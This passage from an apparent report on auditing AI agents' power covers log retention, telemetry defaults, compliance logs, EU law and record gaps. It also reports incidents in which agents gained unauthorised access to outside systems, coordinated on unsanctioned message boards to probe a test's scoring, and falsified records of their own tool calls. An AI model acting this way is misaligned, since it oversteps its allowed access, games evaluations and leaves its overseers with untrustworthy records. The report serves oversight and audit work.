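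| The mail service | That one address sent a message to another, and when | 6 months in Gmail's logs | The firm's mail administrators |
| The rail company | The passenger, train and price | Its own policy | The passenger, and authorities with the legal power |
| The card issuer | The merchant, amount and time | Usually at least five years for UK banks, under money-laundering rules | The cardholder, courts and investigators |

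Anthropic fills two rows here because it both runs the model and makes the agent. If the firm used Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon rather than Anthropic would keep any text that Anthropic's rules require someone to retain. Tools can also send data to other record holders. OpenAI warns that data sent to an outside MCP server falls under that server's retention policy, which the firm may never have read. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages first sends each site's host name to Anthropic to check it against a blocklist, even when another company's cloud serves the model.

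If an auditor asks about the ticket 45 days later, the laptop's transcript, the cloud's data-access log and the sign-in log will have expired under the default settings, and the provider's copy will normally be gone too. The mail log, the booking and the card charge remain. These prove that somebody bought a ticket, but most of the records that would show whether an agent chose it are gone. Only the six-year transcript would still show this, and many firms don't have one.

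Logs that can't be edited can still expire. Microsoft says nobody can change or delete an entry in Entra's sign-in logs, but on the free licence each entry disappears after a week. A firm that wants to keep entries longer has to copy them to its own storage before then.

A 30-day retention period can also be either a maximum or a minimum. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic promises to delete API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Elsewhere it states that it keeps no conversation content by default, except for certain powerful models, for which it requires 30 days of retention. An auditor therefore can't assume that a three-week-old record exists unless the agent used one of those models or the contract requires retention.

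### Defaults that decide what exists

Firms can send an agent's telemetry to a *collector*, a program that receives events and passes them to storage. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on the same software as Claude Code, telemetry export is off until a developer sets `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1` and chooses at least one destination. Anthropic says that if the collector is unreachable, the agent keeps running and drops the data, and no error message appears unless the developer has turned on diagnostics.

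The telemetry events mostly record names and quantities, such as which tool ran, how long it took and how many tokens the model used. Prompts, replies and tool arguments are recorded only if separate settings are turned on. The events also identify the credential that the application uses to call Anthropic, so if a firm runs one assistant for 200 employees, all of its events carry the same identity until a developer adds code to label each request with the employee's name.

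Unless the user opts out, Claude Code sends Anthropic metrics on reliability, speed and patterns of use, without code or file paths. A firm that never set up its own telemetry collector may therefore know less than Anthropic about how often its agents run. Most of these metrics are off by default when the model runs on another company's cloud.

Cowork exports nothing until an administrator enters a collector's address. The `otlpContentCapture` setting on each computer then determines whether events include the text of prompts, replies and tool arguments. Niemi writes in *Monitoring Claude Code/Cowork at scale with OTel in Elastic* that Cowork includes prompts and tool details by default. According to Anthropic, if nobody has configured the setting, some older versions send the text but current versions send only metadata. A firm that relied on the old default could therefore stop logging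 the text when it updates the application, and might not notice until it investigates an incident.

Metadata can be sensitive as well. Cowork's events include the paths of the folders a user connects to a task, regardless of the content setting. A folder name such as `redundancies-2027` could reveal planned job cuts even without the text of a prompt. For people with Anthropic accounts, the events also include an email address.

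Niemi describes how Elastic, a company that makes search and security software, changed the defaults for its own staff so that Claude Code would export prompts and commands. Investigators can match those events, by time and computer, to the records of security software. The agent's telemetry gives the command and the request that led to it, and the security software records which programs started, which files they wrote and which network connections they opened. Few firms are likely to have both, since each needs its own installation and somebody to maintain it.

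AI agents can use Google's cloud services through MCP servers that Google provides. According to Google's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, customers must enable logging of data access through these servers. The basic role for viewing logs doesn't let a user open data-access logs in the default store, where Google keeps them for 30 days unless the customer chooses another period. An auditor with that role could see that an administrator had granted an AI assistant access to payroll files, but not whether the assistant had read them.

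### Compliance logs

Some companies also keep records on their customers' behalf. The activity feed in Anthropic's Compliance API, a service for business customers, covers six years of sign-ins, new chats, file uploads and administrative changes, but not the text of conversations. For Claude Enterprise customers, the API now also covers Cowork and Claude Code. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a single transcript per session that combines prompts, responses and tool activity with a verified user identity. The transcript is held on Anthropic's servers, so the customer doesn't need a collector to get it.

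At launch, this service left out Claude Code on the web and any session that ran through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. It also provides no prompts or responses for applications that connect with an API key, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*. The firm may therefore have a transcript for six years if the engineer asks Cowork to buy her ticket, but the service will supply only administrative events if an assistant the firm built with an API key buys it.

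OpenAI's equivalent is its Compliance Logs Platform for ChatGPT Enterprise. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that customers could export events in files that can't be altered, each covering a fixed period and available within minutes. It also added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex use. These files are good evidence that nobody rewrote an entry, but not that every action was recorded.

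Six years is a long default retention period for such transcripts, because an employer can learn a lot about its staff from them. But they are probably the most useful records for measuring agents' power that an ordinary firm can get without building anything.

### When the provider keeps nothing

Under a *zero data retention* contract, the model provider does not store the prompt or the response after processing a request. Customers have to apply for these contracts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic make exceptions to the no-storage rule. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers and may keep the text of a flagged session for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

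The exceptions to zero retention matter more for agents than for plain chat. Zero retention doesn't cover Anthropic's hosted code-execution tool, which leaves data in a container for up to 30 days, or its hosted agent service, which keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. When an agent runs commands on the customer's own computers, any record of them stays there. Anthropic points out that developers who sign in to Claude Code with a personal account fall outside their firm's contract. Anthropic then keeps the session for 30 days, or for five years if the developer allows it to use the data for training.

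Providers have become less willing to keep no records. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention for its Covered Models, whose capabilities it considers a substantial step up in risk. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, all from its Fable and Mythos families. Anthropic argues in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that serious misuse may be spread over many sessions and accounts, so checking each request without retaining it will miss the pattern. That seems right, and it applies equally to measuring power, because one request shows only one action and an agent's reach becomes visible only over weeks.

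Many banks, hospitals and law firms couldn't accept the requirement, so OpenAI and Anthropic have each designed a system in which software searches for misuse in text that the customer controls. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed the company's system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Anthropic planned to introduce its system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in phases from the autumn.

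| | Anthropic's system | OpenAI's system |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text can stay | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's with keys that only the customer holds |
| Who receives an alert | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets only the category and severity |
| Review by the provider's staff | Not required | Only of material that the customer chooses to share |

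Anthropic consulted over 100 customers on the design of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, including every US bank that regulators consider globally important. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that these were large, self-selected buyers, so their views may not represent the market.

Where the text is held determines whom an outsider has to ask for it. A provider that holds 30 days of text from 500 firms could, in principle, compute an indicator for all of them with one method. If each firm holds its own text, a regulator may need to make 500 requests. The firms with the strictest confidentiality rules are the most likely to hold their own text, and some of them use agents for the work where power matters most, such as moving money or handling patients' records.

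### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest duty to keep logs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system in use. It prescribes specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, developers largely decide which events to log.

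Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. The "provider" is whoever places the high-risk system on the market under its own name, which may not be the company that runs the underlying model. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period. Six months is much longer than most of the defaults in the first table, so a deployer that keeps the default settings could break the law when its logs are automatically deleted.

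These duties don't apply yet. The EU has moved the starting dates to December 2027 for systems in listed fields, such as recruitment and public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The housing office's system would probably count as high-risk because it helps decide who gets public assistance, but the travel assistant probably wouldn't. The Act classifies systems by their field of use and the harm they could do there, not by how much authority they hold, so an agent that can assign itself any role in a firm's cloud account isn't high-risk for that reason alone.

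A duty to keep logs doesn't give the public a right to read them. National authorities can request them from the provider of a high-risk system if they give reasons, and must protect any trade secrets they find. Individuals can use data-protection law to ask what a company holds about them, but each person gets only their own part of the record. An applicant refused housing might learn what the system recorded in her case but couldn't find out how many other refusals it influenced.

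The European Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has begun with requests for information. A request must be meant to check whether the provider complies with its duties, which for the most capable models include tracking and reporting serious incidents. A request could therefore cover logs of an incident, but a general survey of how much money agents control would be harder to justify. The Commission also can't obtain text the provider never kept.

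In the United States, Illinois has an audit law that starts in 2028. Audits could improve the evidence on deployed agents if auditors can see records of use. Auditors who see only a developer's written safety procedures would learn very little about what its customers' agents are allowed to do.

### Courts, evaluators and researchers

Court orders can override deletion schedules. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, in a copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The order never covered API customers with zero retention, and OpenAI's duty to preserve new output ended that September. The court later required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

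The plaintiffs' sample of ChatGPT conversations is larger than any that academic researchers have had from a chatbot company, but it does little for the study of power. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted to know whether ChatGPT reproduced news articles, and the rules of the case restrict what they can do with the conversations. Lawsuits also begin after a dispute, by which time most records kept for 30 days are gone. Courts will probably be best at reconstructing single incidents in which someone lost money and had a reason to save the evidence.

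Outside evaluators could look at a company's records before anything goes wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic had already said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

How much embedded evaluators can reveal about the power of deployed AI systems depends on which records they may read. With access to a company's internal agents, they could check the figures it publishes about those agents and fill gaps, such as how many had started other agents, without seeing customer data. For agents that customers run, the evaluators would depend on what the provider has retained, and the new systems that let customers hold their own data would put some of the most consequential deployments out of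 reach. Evaluators who work inside a company also usually need its consent to publish, so the terms of publication matter as much as those of access.

Independent researchers have the least access. They can use public registries and code, and any figures companies release, but they have no general right to deployment logs. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request data from very large platforms and search engines, but only to study systemic risks in the EU. ChatGPT is now covered, but only as a search engine, so it's unclear whether a researcher could get data on its agent features.

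Researchers could also ask volunteers for copies of the transcripts that Claude Code keeps on their laptops, which wouldn't require Anthropic's help. Volunteers would probably remove embarrassing sessions, and employees may not have the right to share their employer's code. Even so, researchers could connect the same person's approvals, commands and results, which they can't do with a provider's published totals.

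### What the privacy objection covers

There are good reasons to restrict access to these logs. A transcript can contain medical records, passwords, unpublished accounts and messages from people who never agreed to use an AI system. Some firms that Anthropic consulted must follow rules about who may see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports. Sharing data with one more company can also require a firm to notify every client and change contracts. The logs can also reveal trade secrets. The instructions a firm gives its agents may be much of what makes its product work, and a provider's usage figures could show competitors which customers it is winning.

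The objection to handing over transcripts is strong, but it is much weaker for counts. The share of actions approved automatically, the number of agents running and the number of people an agent acts for can all come from metadata. Spending limits are just numbers. Metadata are far less useful for judging the consequences of an action, because they usually leave out the command itself. Measuring what an agent can do, and not only how active it is, therefore requires some access to content.

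Publishing only *aggregates*, such as totals and averages, protects most individuals but hides the extremes. Suppose 999 agents may each spend £200 and one may spend £5 million. The mean limit is about £5,200 and the median is £200, so neither figure reveals that one agent can spend £5 million. Reporting the largest limit would reveal it, though in a small industry everyone might guess whose agent it was.

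A *minimum group size*, like the one in Anthropic's study of tool calls, protects people and firms by suppressing any figure that rests on too few of them. This hides a powerful agent that only one bank uses, and it can still fail to protect the bank. If one table reports that agents at 20 banks froze 5,000 accounts, and another reports 4,200 for the same banks without one of them, anyone can work out that the missing bank's agents froze 800. To prevent this, publishers have to suppress more figures or add random errors. They could at least report how many groups they dropped and what share of activity those groups represented, so that readers know whether the rule removed 0.1% of the calls or 15%.

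Under *supervised access*, approved researchers analyse detailed records in a secure environment, and staff check the results before they leave it. This preserves extreme values and lets researchers link records, so it is the best of the three for studying power. But whoever runs the environment decides which data to include and which projects to admit. Other researchers can't easily repeat the work, and a company that reviews results for trade secrets could hold back those it dislikes. An independent host, such as a statistics agency, would reduce that conflict of interest, but the data would have to leave the company.

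A log of who opened the records would make supervision easier to check. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a log for API customers that lists occasions when Anthropic's staff manually viewed their content. Customers have to request the log, and it doesn't cover automated processing, Cowork or the other Claude apps.

The automated monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI have designed examines detailed text without showing it to the provider's staff, but its alerts concern misuse, not how much power agents have. If a bank properly authorises an agent to move £5 million a day and the agent does so without fault, there is no misuse to flag. The number of alerts could therefore fall to zero while agents' control over money grew every month.

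Software in the customer's own cloud could also compute a few agreed figures and release only those, such as the share of actions that a person approved and the largest spending limit, reported as a broad range. An auditor could check a random sample against the original logs on the customer's premises. Transcripts would stay where they are, and a single agent with a very high spending limit would still be visible, because the figure reports the largest limit. The firm would first have to turn on its telemetry.

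## What the records miss and how gaps can be found

Even if every company opened its logs to auditors, the logs would not record everything AI agents do. This affects every indicator, because a low count of emails or payments can mean either that an agent did little or that nobody recorded what it did. An auditor who knows why an entry is missing is more likely to find another trace of the same action.

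### Five causes of missing records

| Cause | Example | Where a trace may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing recorded the event | An agent's log shows one command, which started a script that sent 50 emails | The mail server's log |
| The entry is under another name | An agent signed in with an engineer's password | The agent's session log, matched by time |
| Several organisations hold parts of it | A firm's agent asked a travel agency's agent to book a hotel | Both organisations' logs, if somebody can match them |
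| Somebody or something deleted it | A log expired after 30 days, or a move to new storage destroyed it | Backups, or another system's record of the action |
| There was no event to record | An engineer keeps taking the train that an assistant once suggested | Interviews and experiments |

One action can have several of these problems. If an agent uses the engineer's password to book a room on a hotel's website, and her firm's logs expire after 30 days, the only record two months later may be the hotel's, under her name. Published figures can also omit records that exist, as when Anthropic drops small groups of tool calls to protect privacy.

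Records split between organisations will probably become more common as agents deal with one another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that coordinates several agents) responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. That works if one firm is clearly in charge. But if a firm's agent negotiates a price with a hotel's agent, each side may run its own orchestration software and have no access to the other's logs. A shared booking number would be enough to match the two records if both agents stored it.

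### Agents without a model provider

The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. If the office assistant used such a model on the firm's own machines, no outside company would receive its requests to the model. A study of a provider's traffic, such as Anthropic's analysis of nearly a million tool calls, can't include an agent like this. The rail company and the card issuer would still record the ticket.

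Firms can have good reasons to run open-weight models on their own infrastructure. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, wanted to use AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion into its systems. Commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own infrastructure, which also kept sensitive data inside its systems. The commercial providers' logs may include the refused requests, but they can't include the analysis because it ran on Hugging Face's infrastructure.

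Download counts don't show how many agents run on local models, since one downloaded copy of a model can run a thousand agents or none. Some people choose local models to keep their work confidential, and others to avoid commercial models' safety filters, so highly confidential work and deliberate misuse are probably both more common among agents in general than in any provider's logs.

### Influence without an event

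Better logging can't capture every effect an assistant has. In March, the office assistant suggests the 8:15 train to Leeds, and the engineer likes it and books it herself every Thursday until the summer. The assistant's log contains only the one suggestion, and nothing in the rail company's records links her bookings to it. Sharma and colleagues had the same problem with chatbot advice that users followed later.

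Dependence is even harder to find in records, because it concerns what would happen if the assistant were gone. If the last employee who knew how to arrange group travel leaves the firm, the assistant gains power over the firm's trips, even though its permissions and activity may not change.

An outage can provide some evidence of how much staff depend on an AI assistant. If they normally book 40 trips a day and still book 36 on a day when the assistant is down, they can manage without it. If they book only 5, they may depend on it heavily, or they may have put off their bookings until the next day. The firm could tell which by counting bookings over the rest of the week. Asking staff to do without the assistant for longer would be a better test, but more expensive.

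### What a checkable claim must name

Companies often make claims about their agents that depend on complete records, such as "every action is logged". Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, explain what such a claim needs before anyone can check it. They borrow the idea from professional auditing, where the auditor settles the criteria and makes sure the evidence is obtainable before accepting the job. A claim must name four things:

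- the policy it refers to, including the version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our assistant never overspends" is hard to check because it doesn't specify a spending limit, a period or which records to use. A checkable version might be that, under version 2 of the firm's travel policy, no ticket the assistant bought between 1 and 31 March cost more than £200. This could be checked against the travel agency's account and the card issuer's list of charges, and a single ticket over £200 would refute it.

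The paper's decision rule allows three verdicts. A claim is *contradicted* if the records show that an action it covers broke the policy. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action it covers and if all of those actions complied. In all other cases it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record. Because of this last verdict, a firm cannot treat a lack of recorded violations as proof that there were none.

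Zhao and colleagues add three conditions because of how agents keep records. An agent usually writes its own log, and often nothing else records each action, so auditors need an independent record to check that the log covers everything. Agents also often record their own approvals. If the policy requires a person to approve each email, evidence of the approval must come from a system the agent doesn't control and must cover the action's arguments, such as the recipient and the attachment. Finally, auditors must check that a log is complete as well as intact, because an unaltered log can still lack entries.

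### One email policy, checked against three logs

Zhao and colleagues apply these rules to a fictional firm whose agent summarizes documents and emails them. The firm claims that "a person approves every external email". They replace this with a narrower claim, that every email the agent sent outside the firm with an attachment in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Before an email is sent, the policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

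Three systems keep the records. The agent writes its own log, an authorization server logs permission grants, and a mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and a tool for sending email to any address. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent, so the auditor can't yet tell whether the claim is true.

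The logs then arrive and show no problem with the first email, `tx-19`. The authorization server recorded the user's approval at 10:02:11, and four seconds later the gateway delivered the email to the approved recipient with the approved attachment.

The second email, `tx-23`, went to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window, under the user's account, but the server's log has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete for the period when somebody could have issued one, this email broke the policy and contradicts the claim about March. The user may well have clicked "yes" and meant it, but according to Zhao and colleagues, the IETF's draft on agent identity also states that such a confirmation isn't an authorization by itself.

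For the third email, `tx-31`, the agent's log lacks the identifier that would link the email to a grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. A grant may have existed, so the auditor can't reach a verdict on this email. The auditor should report the lost log as a separate failure.

In the final part of the case, the agent's log is signed and passes every check. It lists three emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra email by a route its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can't tell which happened without another record that identifies the sender.

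The single violation contradicts the claim, regardless of the two undecidable emails. Even without `tx-23`, the claim would not be supported until the auditor had matched every March delivery to a grant.

This difference in the evidence required also applies to indicators of power. One £900 charge proves that the travel assistant could spend £900, but proving that it never spent more than £200 requires a record of every purchase it made. Records are therefore generally better at showing that an agent has at least a certain amount of power than at showing that it has no more.

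### Why a signed log can be incomplete

A digital signature proves who supplied the entries in a log and that nobody has changed them since. In a *hash chain*, each entry also contains the hash of the one before, so a change to an old entry breaks the link to the next. Someone who controls the whole log could still rewrite the chain from the beginning without being detected, unless an outside party has kept a copy of an earlier hash.

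None of these protections can reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails with valid grants and logs both. In the other, it does the same but also sends a third email without a grant and doesn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both histories, with valid signatures, so an auditor who reads only that log has to give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

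*Hearsay*, another 2026 preprint, which the paper cites, introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over the log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but a hash chain can't be expected to catch an entry that was already false or missing when the software built the chain.

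Zhao and colleagues recommend designating a second system, such as a mail gateway, to record each class of consequential action, and routinely comparing the two records. The second record must also contain the fields needed to judge compliance. The IETF draft's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not arguments such as the recipient, so a log could satisfy the draft and still not show whether an email complied with P-7.

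The method has not been tested, and the email case is a teaching example. The researchers propose testing the method by planting known violations, removing some of the records and counting how often it gives the right verdict. The proofs also rest on two assumptions that can fail in practice: that independent systems accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them.

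### Estimating what two records both missed

If two records cover the same kind of action, their overlap can give a rough estimate of how many actions both missed. Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see what share of it has marks.

For example, an agent's log lists 960 emails in a month, the mail gateway's log lists 900, and 870 appear in both.

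| | In the gateway's log | Not in the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's log | 870 | 90 |
| Not in the agent's log | 30 | Unknown |

Together, the records show 870 + 90 + 30 = 990 emails. The agent's log contains 870 of the gateway's 900, so its coverage of those emails is about 96.7%. If it has the same coverage of all emails, the total is

N ≈ 960 × 900 / 870 ≈ 993

and about 3 emails are in neither record. The standard error is only about 2 emails, so chance is a small source of error here. The assumptions matter much more.

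The main assumption is *independence*, meaning that an email is equally likely to appear in the agent's log whether or not the gateway recorded it. A channel that neither system covers violates this assumption. If the agent also sent 50 emails through such a channel, for example a webmail page, the counts in the table and the estimate of 993 would stay the same, but the true total would be about 1,043.

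Shared gaps can also be partial, for example if a network fault makes both systems lose some of the same emails. Let θ be the odds that an email in the gateway's log is also in the agent's log, divided by the same odds for an email that isn't in the gateway's log. The number missing from both records is then

missing = θ × (90 × 30) / 870

If the records are independent, θ is 1 and about 3 emails are missing. If θ is 10, about 31 are missing. Nobody can calculate θ from these two records, because that requires the unknown number in the table. A third record, such as a list of emails that recipients received, could help.

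The estimate can also be too high. This would happen if the agent's software saved emails to its log mainly when the gateway was down, because the two records would then overlap less than independent ones. Shared gaps seem more likely, because the same outage or careless setting can affect several of a firm's systems.

Matching errors also distort the estimate. If 10 of the 870 true matches lacked an identifier and the auditor failed to pair them, the estimate would rise from 993 to about 1,005, although no more emails were missing. Some entries may also not be emails the agent sent. The 90 entries found only in the agent's log could be attempts that failed before reaching the gateway. Those should not count, and without them the estimate would drop to 900, because the 870 emails left in the agent's log all appear in the gateway's log. The 30 entries found only in the gateway's log could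 come from a person using the same account.

Auditors should therefore investigate the 120 unmatched entries before they use the formula, and they may well learn more from those entries than from the estimate of 3 missing emails. A firm can also test coverage by having the agent send 100 known emails and counting how many appear in each log. Unlike the formula, this test can reveal a route that both logs miss, but only if the tester thinks to use that route.

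### How long three incidents took to come to light

In three cases that became public in 2026, AI agents gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. AI companies were training or testing the agents in all three, so the cases are not evidence of how often agents in ordinary use do this. But the systems were real, and the cases show who noticed the access, how soon and from which records.

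In the first, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines accessed non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This happened on 18 June, and OpenAI reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days later (83 by Australian time, since it was already early on 19 June there). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from emails and messages tabled in parliament.

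The government had not noticed the access. After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs and found the access there. Its security team had documented the case by 12 August, about 55 days into the 84-day delay, and OpenAI told the government 29 days later. It sent the report to a public inbox for security tips, where staff saw it about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office learned of the access nine days after OpenAI's email.

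According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems failed to detect the access. If the portal's access logs from June had expired, the government would have had nothing to compare with OpenAI's account.

That account also changed. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. On 28 September, it apologised for the incidents and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI now said that the model had retrieved credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records.

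OpenAI's agents had also interacted with three other Australian public bodies. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said those interactions appeared "entirely normal". But IT-Online reported that OpenAI later said a crime statistics system had returned configuration data and logs, and that it was unclear how much of what the agents retrieved from a Victorian health system should have been accessible. Determining that requires the agency's access rules as well as OpenAI's records.

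Anthropic's case took at least as long to discover. In tests of hacking skills, its Claude models entered the systems of three organisations, first in April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic began looking after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July after finding suspicious transcripts, and identified all three incidents the next day. The earliest incident therefore went undiscovered for 85 to 114 days, depending on its date in April.

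Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July. Two of them had not detected anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on 30 July. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed.

Missing records didn't cause the delay, since Anthropic already had the transcripts. The models' instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but the test environments did have a connection. Someone who read a transcript and trusted the instructions could easily have mistaken a real intrusion for part of an exercise. Network logs could have corrected that mistake by showing traffic to outside systems. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary) reports that Anthropic said it could have done more to review network logs and transcripts. The Citizen's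 *Claude gains unauthorised 'real-world' access in AI hacking scandal* (2026) reports that the company also promised to publish a redacted transcript of one incident, which would let outsiders check at least part of its account.

Delays like these affect any regular count of incidents. A report on June, published in July, would have missed the Medicare case, and a report on April would have missed Anthropic's. A sudden rise in reported incidents in late summer could mean that agents had become more dangerous or that companies had started reading their old transcripts. Publishers can help readers tell which by listing when each incident happened and when it was discovered, and by revising earlier totals.

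### What the Hugging Face records could establish

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion into its systems. Its automated monitoring used a language model to sort through security telemetry, and several signals together revealed the attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the incident on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used. OpenAI publicly connected its own tests to the attack five days later.

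*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions the agent took between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs in a computing environment the agent had used, and inferred from them that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to a hacking test.

OpenAI's internal records supported a different account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without authorisation. Its researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly interested in how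 the test's scoring worked, not in stealing answers. Hugging Face had detailed records of the agents' actions, but only OpenAI had records of their reasoning and most of their coordination.

METR also checked the board against the transcripts. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. But the transcripts had gaps, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had erased recent activity, so METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

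This check worked because a reset erased part of a transcript but left the message on the board. The check is less informative about agents that communicated elsewhere, because OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for traces of that board. METR found evidence of other channels, but its searches suggested that they carried only a small minority of the relevant communication.

In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified part of the record of their own tool calls, so the transcript didn't match what the computer had done. The proofs in *Auditable Claims* assume that records contain no such fabrications. Every case METR found was a small and obvious test, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. It also couldn't rule out that agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had gained control over more of OpenAI's systems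 by then, but it considered a material change unlikely.

OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation, 26 June to 13 July. METR's remit did not cover the unauthorised message boards that had existed in OpenAI's training runs since May, agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, or whether the agents had used the same board to attack anyone else. METR did not establish how much of the wider pattern this incident represented.

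The volume of records was also a problem, because most transcripts were extremely long, often millions of tokens, and the researchers had only six days. They gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the researchers could only partly check. The researchers found several errors in it, including invented differences between two sets of transcripts and a summary that did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. METR did not catch the model lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

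## Whether the indicators add up to a measure of power

Suppose auditors have complete, reliable figures for two deployments of AI agents. They score each deployment from 0 to 10 on permissions, money and reach, and want to know which has more power.

| Deployment | Permissions | Money | Reach | Average with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
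| B | 3 | 8 | 6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |

A ranks above B if permissions get 60% of the weight, but B ranks above A if permissions, money and reach are weighted equally. If money and reach split the remaining weight evenly, A moves ahead once the weight on permissions passes about 48%. The auditors can't determine from the records whether that weight should be 47% or 49%.

### What a weight means

The weights determine how much of one indicator makes up for a lack of another. With the first set of weights, one point of permissions makes up for three points of money. Gross domestic product also adds up unlike things, but its weights reflect relative prices, as the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) points out. An index of power can't be weighted this way, because no market sets the price of permission to delete a database relative to a number of users.

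Designers or users of AI risk scores therefore choose the weights themselves. *CORTEX* (2025) supplies default weights and expects users to adjust them to their own priorities. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) lets the reader decide how much a model's capability should count against its safety score. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets a combined score of 80 if capability has no weight, 40 if it has all the weight, and about 57 if it has half. Letting readers choose is honest, but two readers can rank the same models in opposite orders.

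The 0-to-10 scores also depend on the choice of scale. If £1 million scores 10, an agent with £10,000 scores 0.1 on a linear scale and 6.7 on a logarithmic scale that starts at £1.

An index also needs a value for every indicator. If a bank won't disclose its agents' spending limits, the auditors must leave the bank out or fill the gap with an estimate. The OECD handbook warns that most methods for filling gaps assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on how large it is, and that no statistical test can confirm this assumption. Its example is high-income households, which are less likely to report their income. If banks and hospitals disclose the least, filling their gaps with averages could make some of the most powerful deployments look ordinary.

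A single number could still help a regulator with 20 inspectors for 10,000 deployments decide which to inspect first. The OECD says composite indexes are easier to interpret than many separate indicators, though it warns that users often misinterpret them.

### Averages, profiles and thresholds

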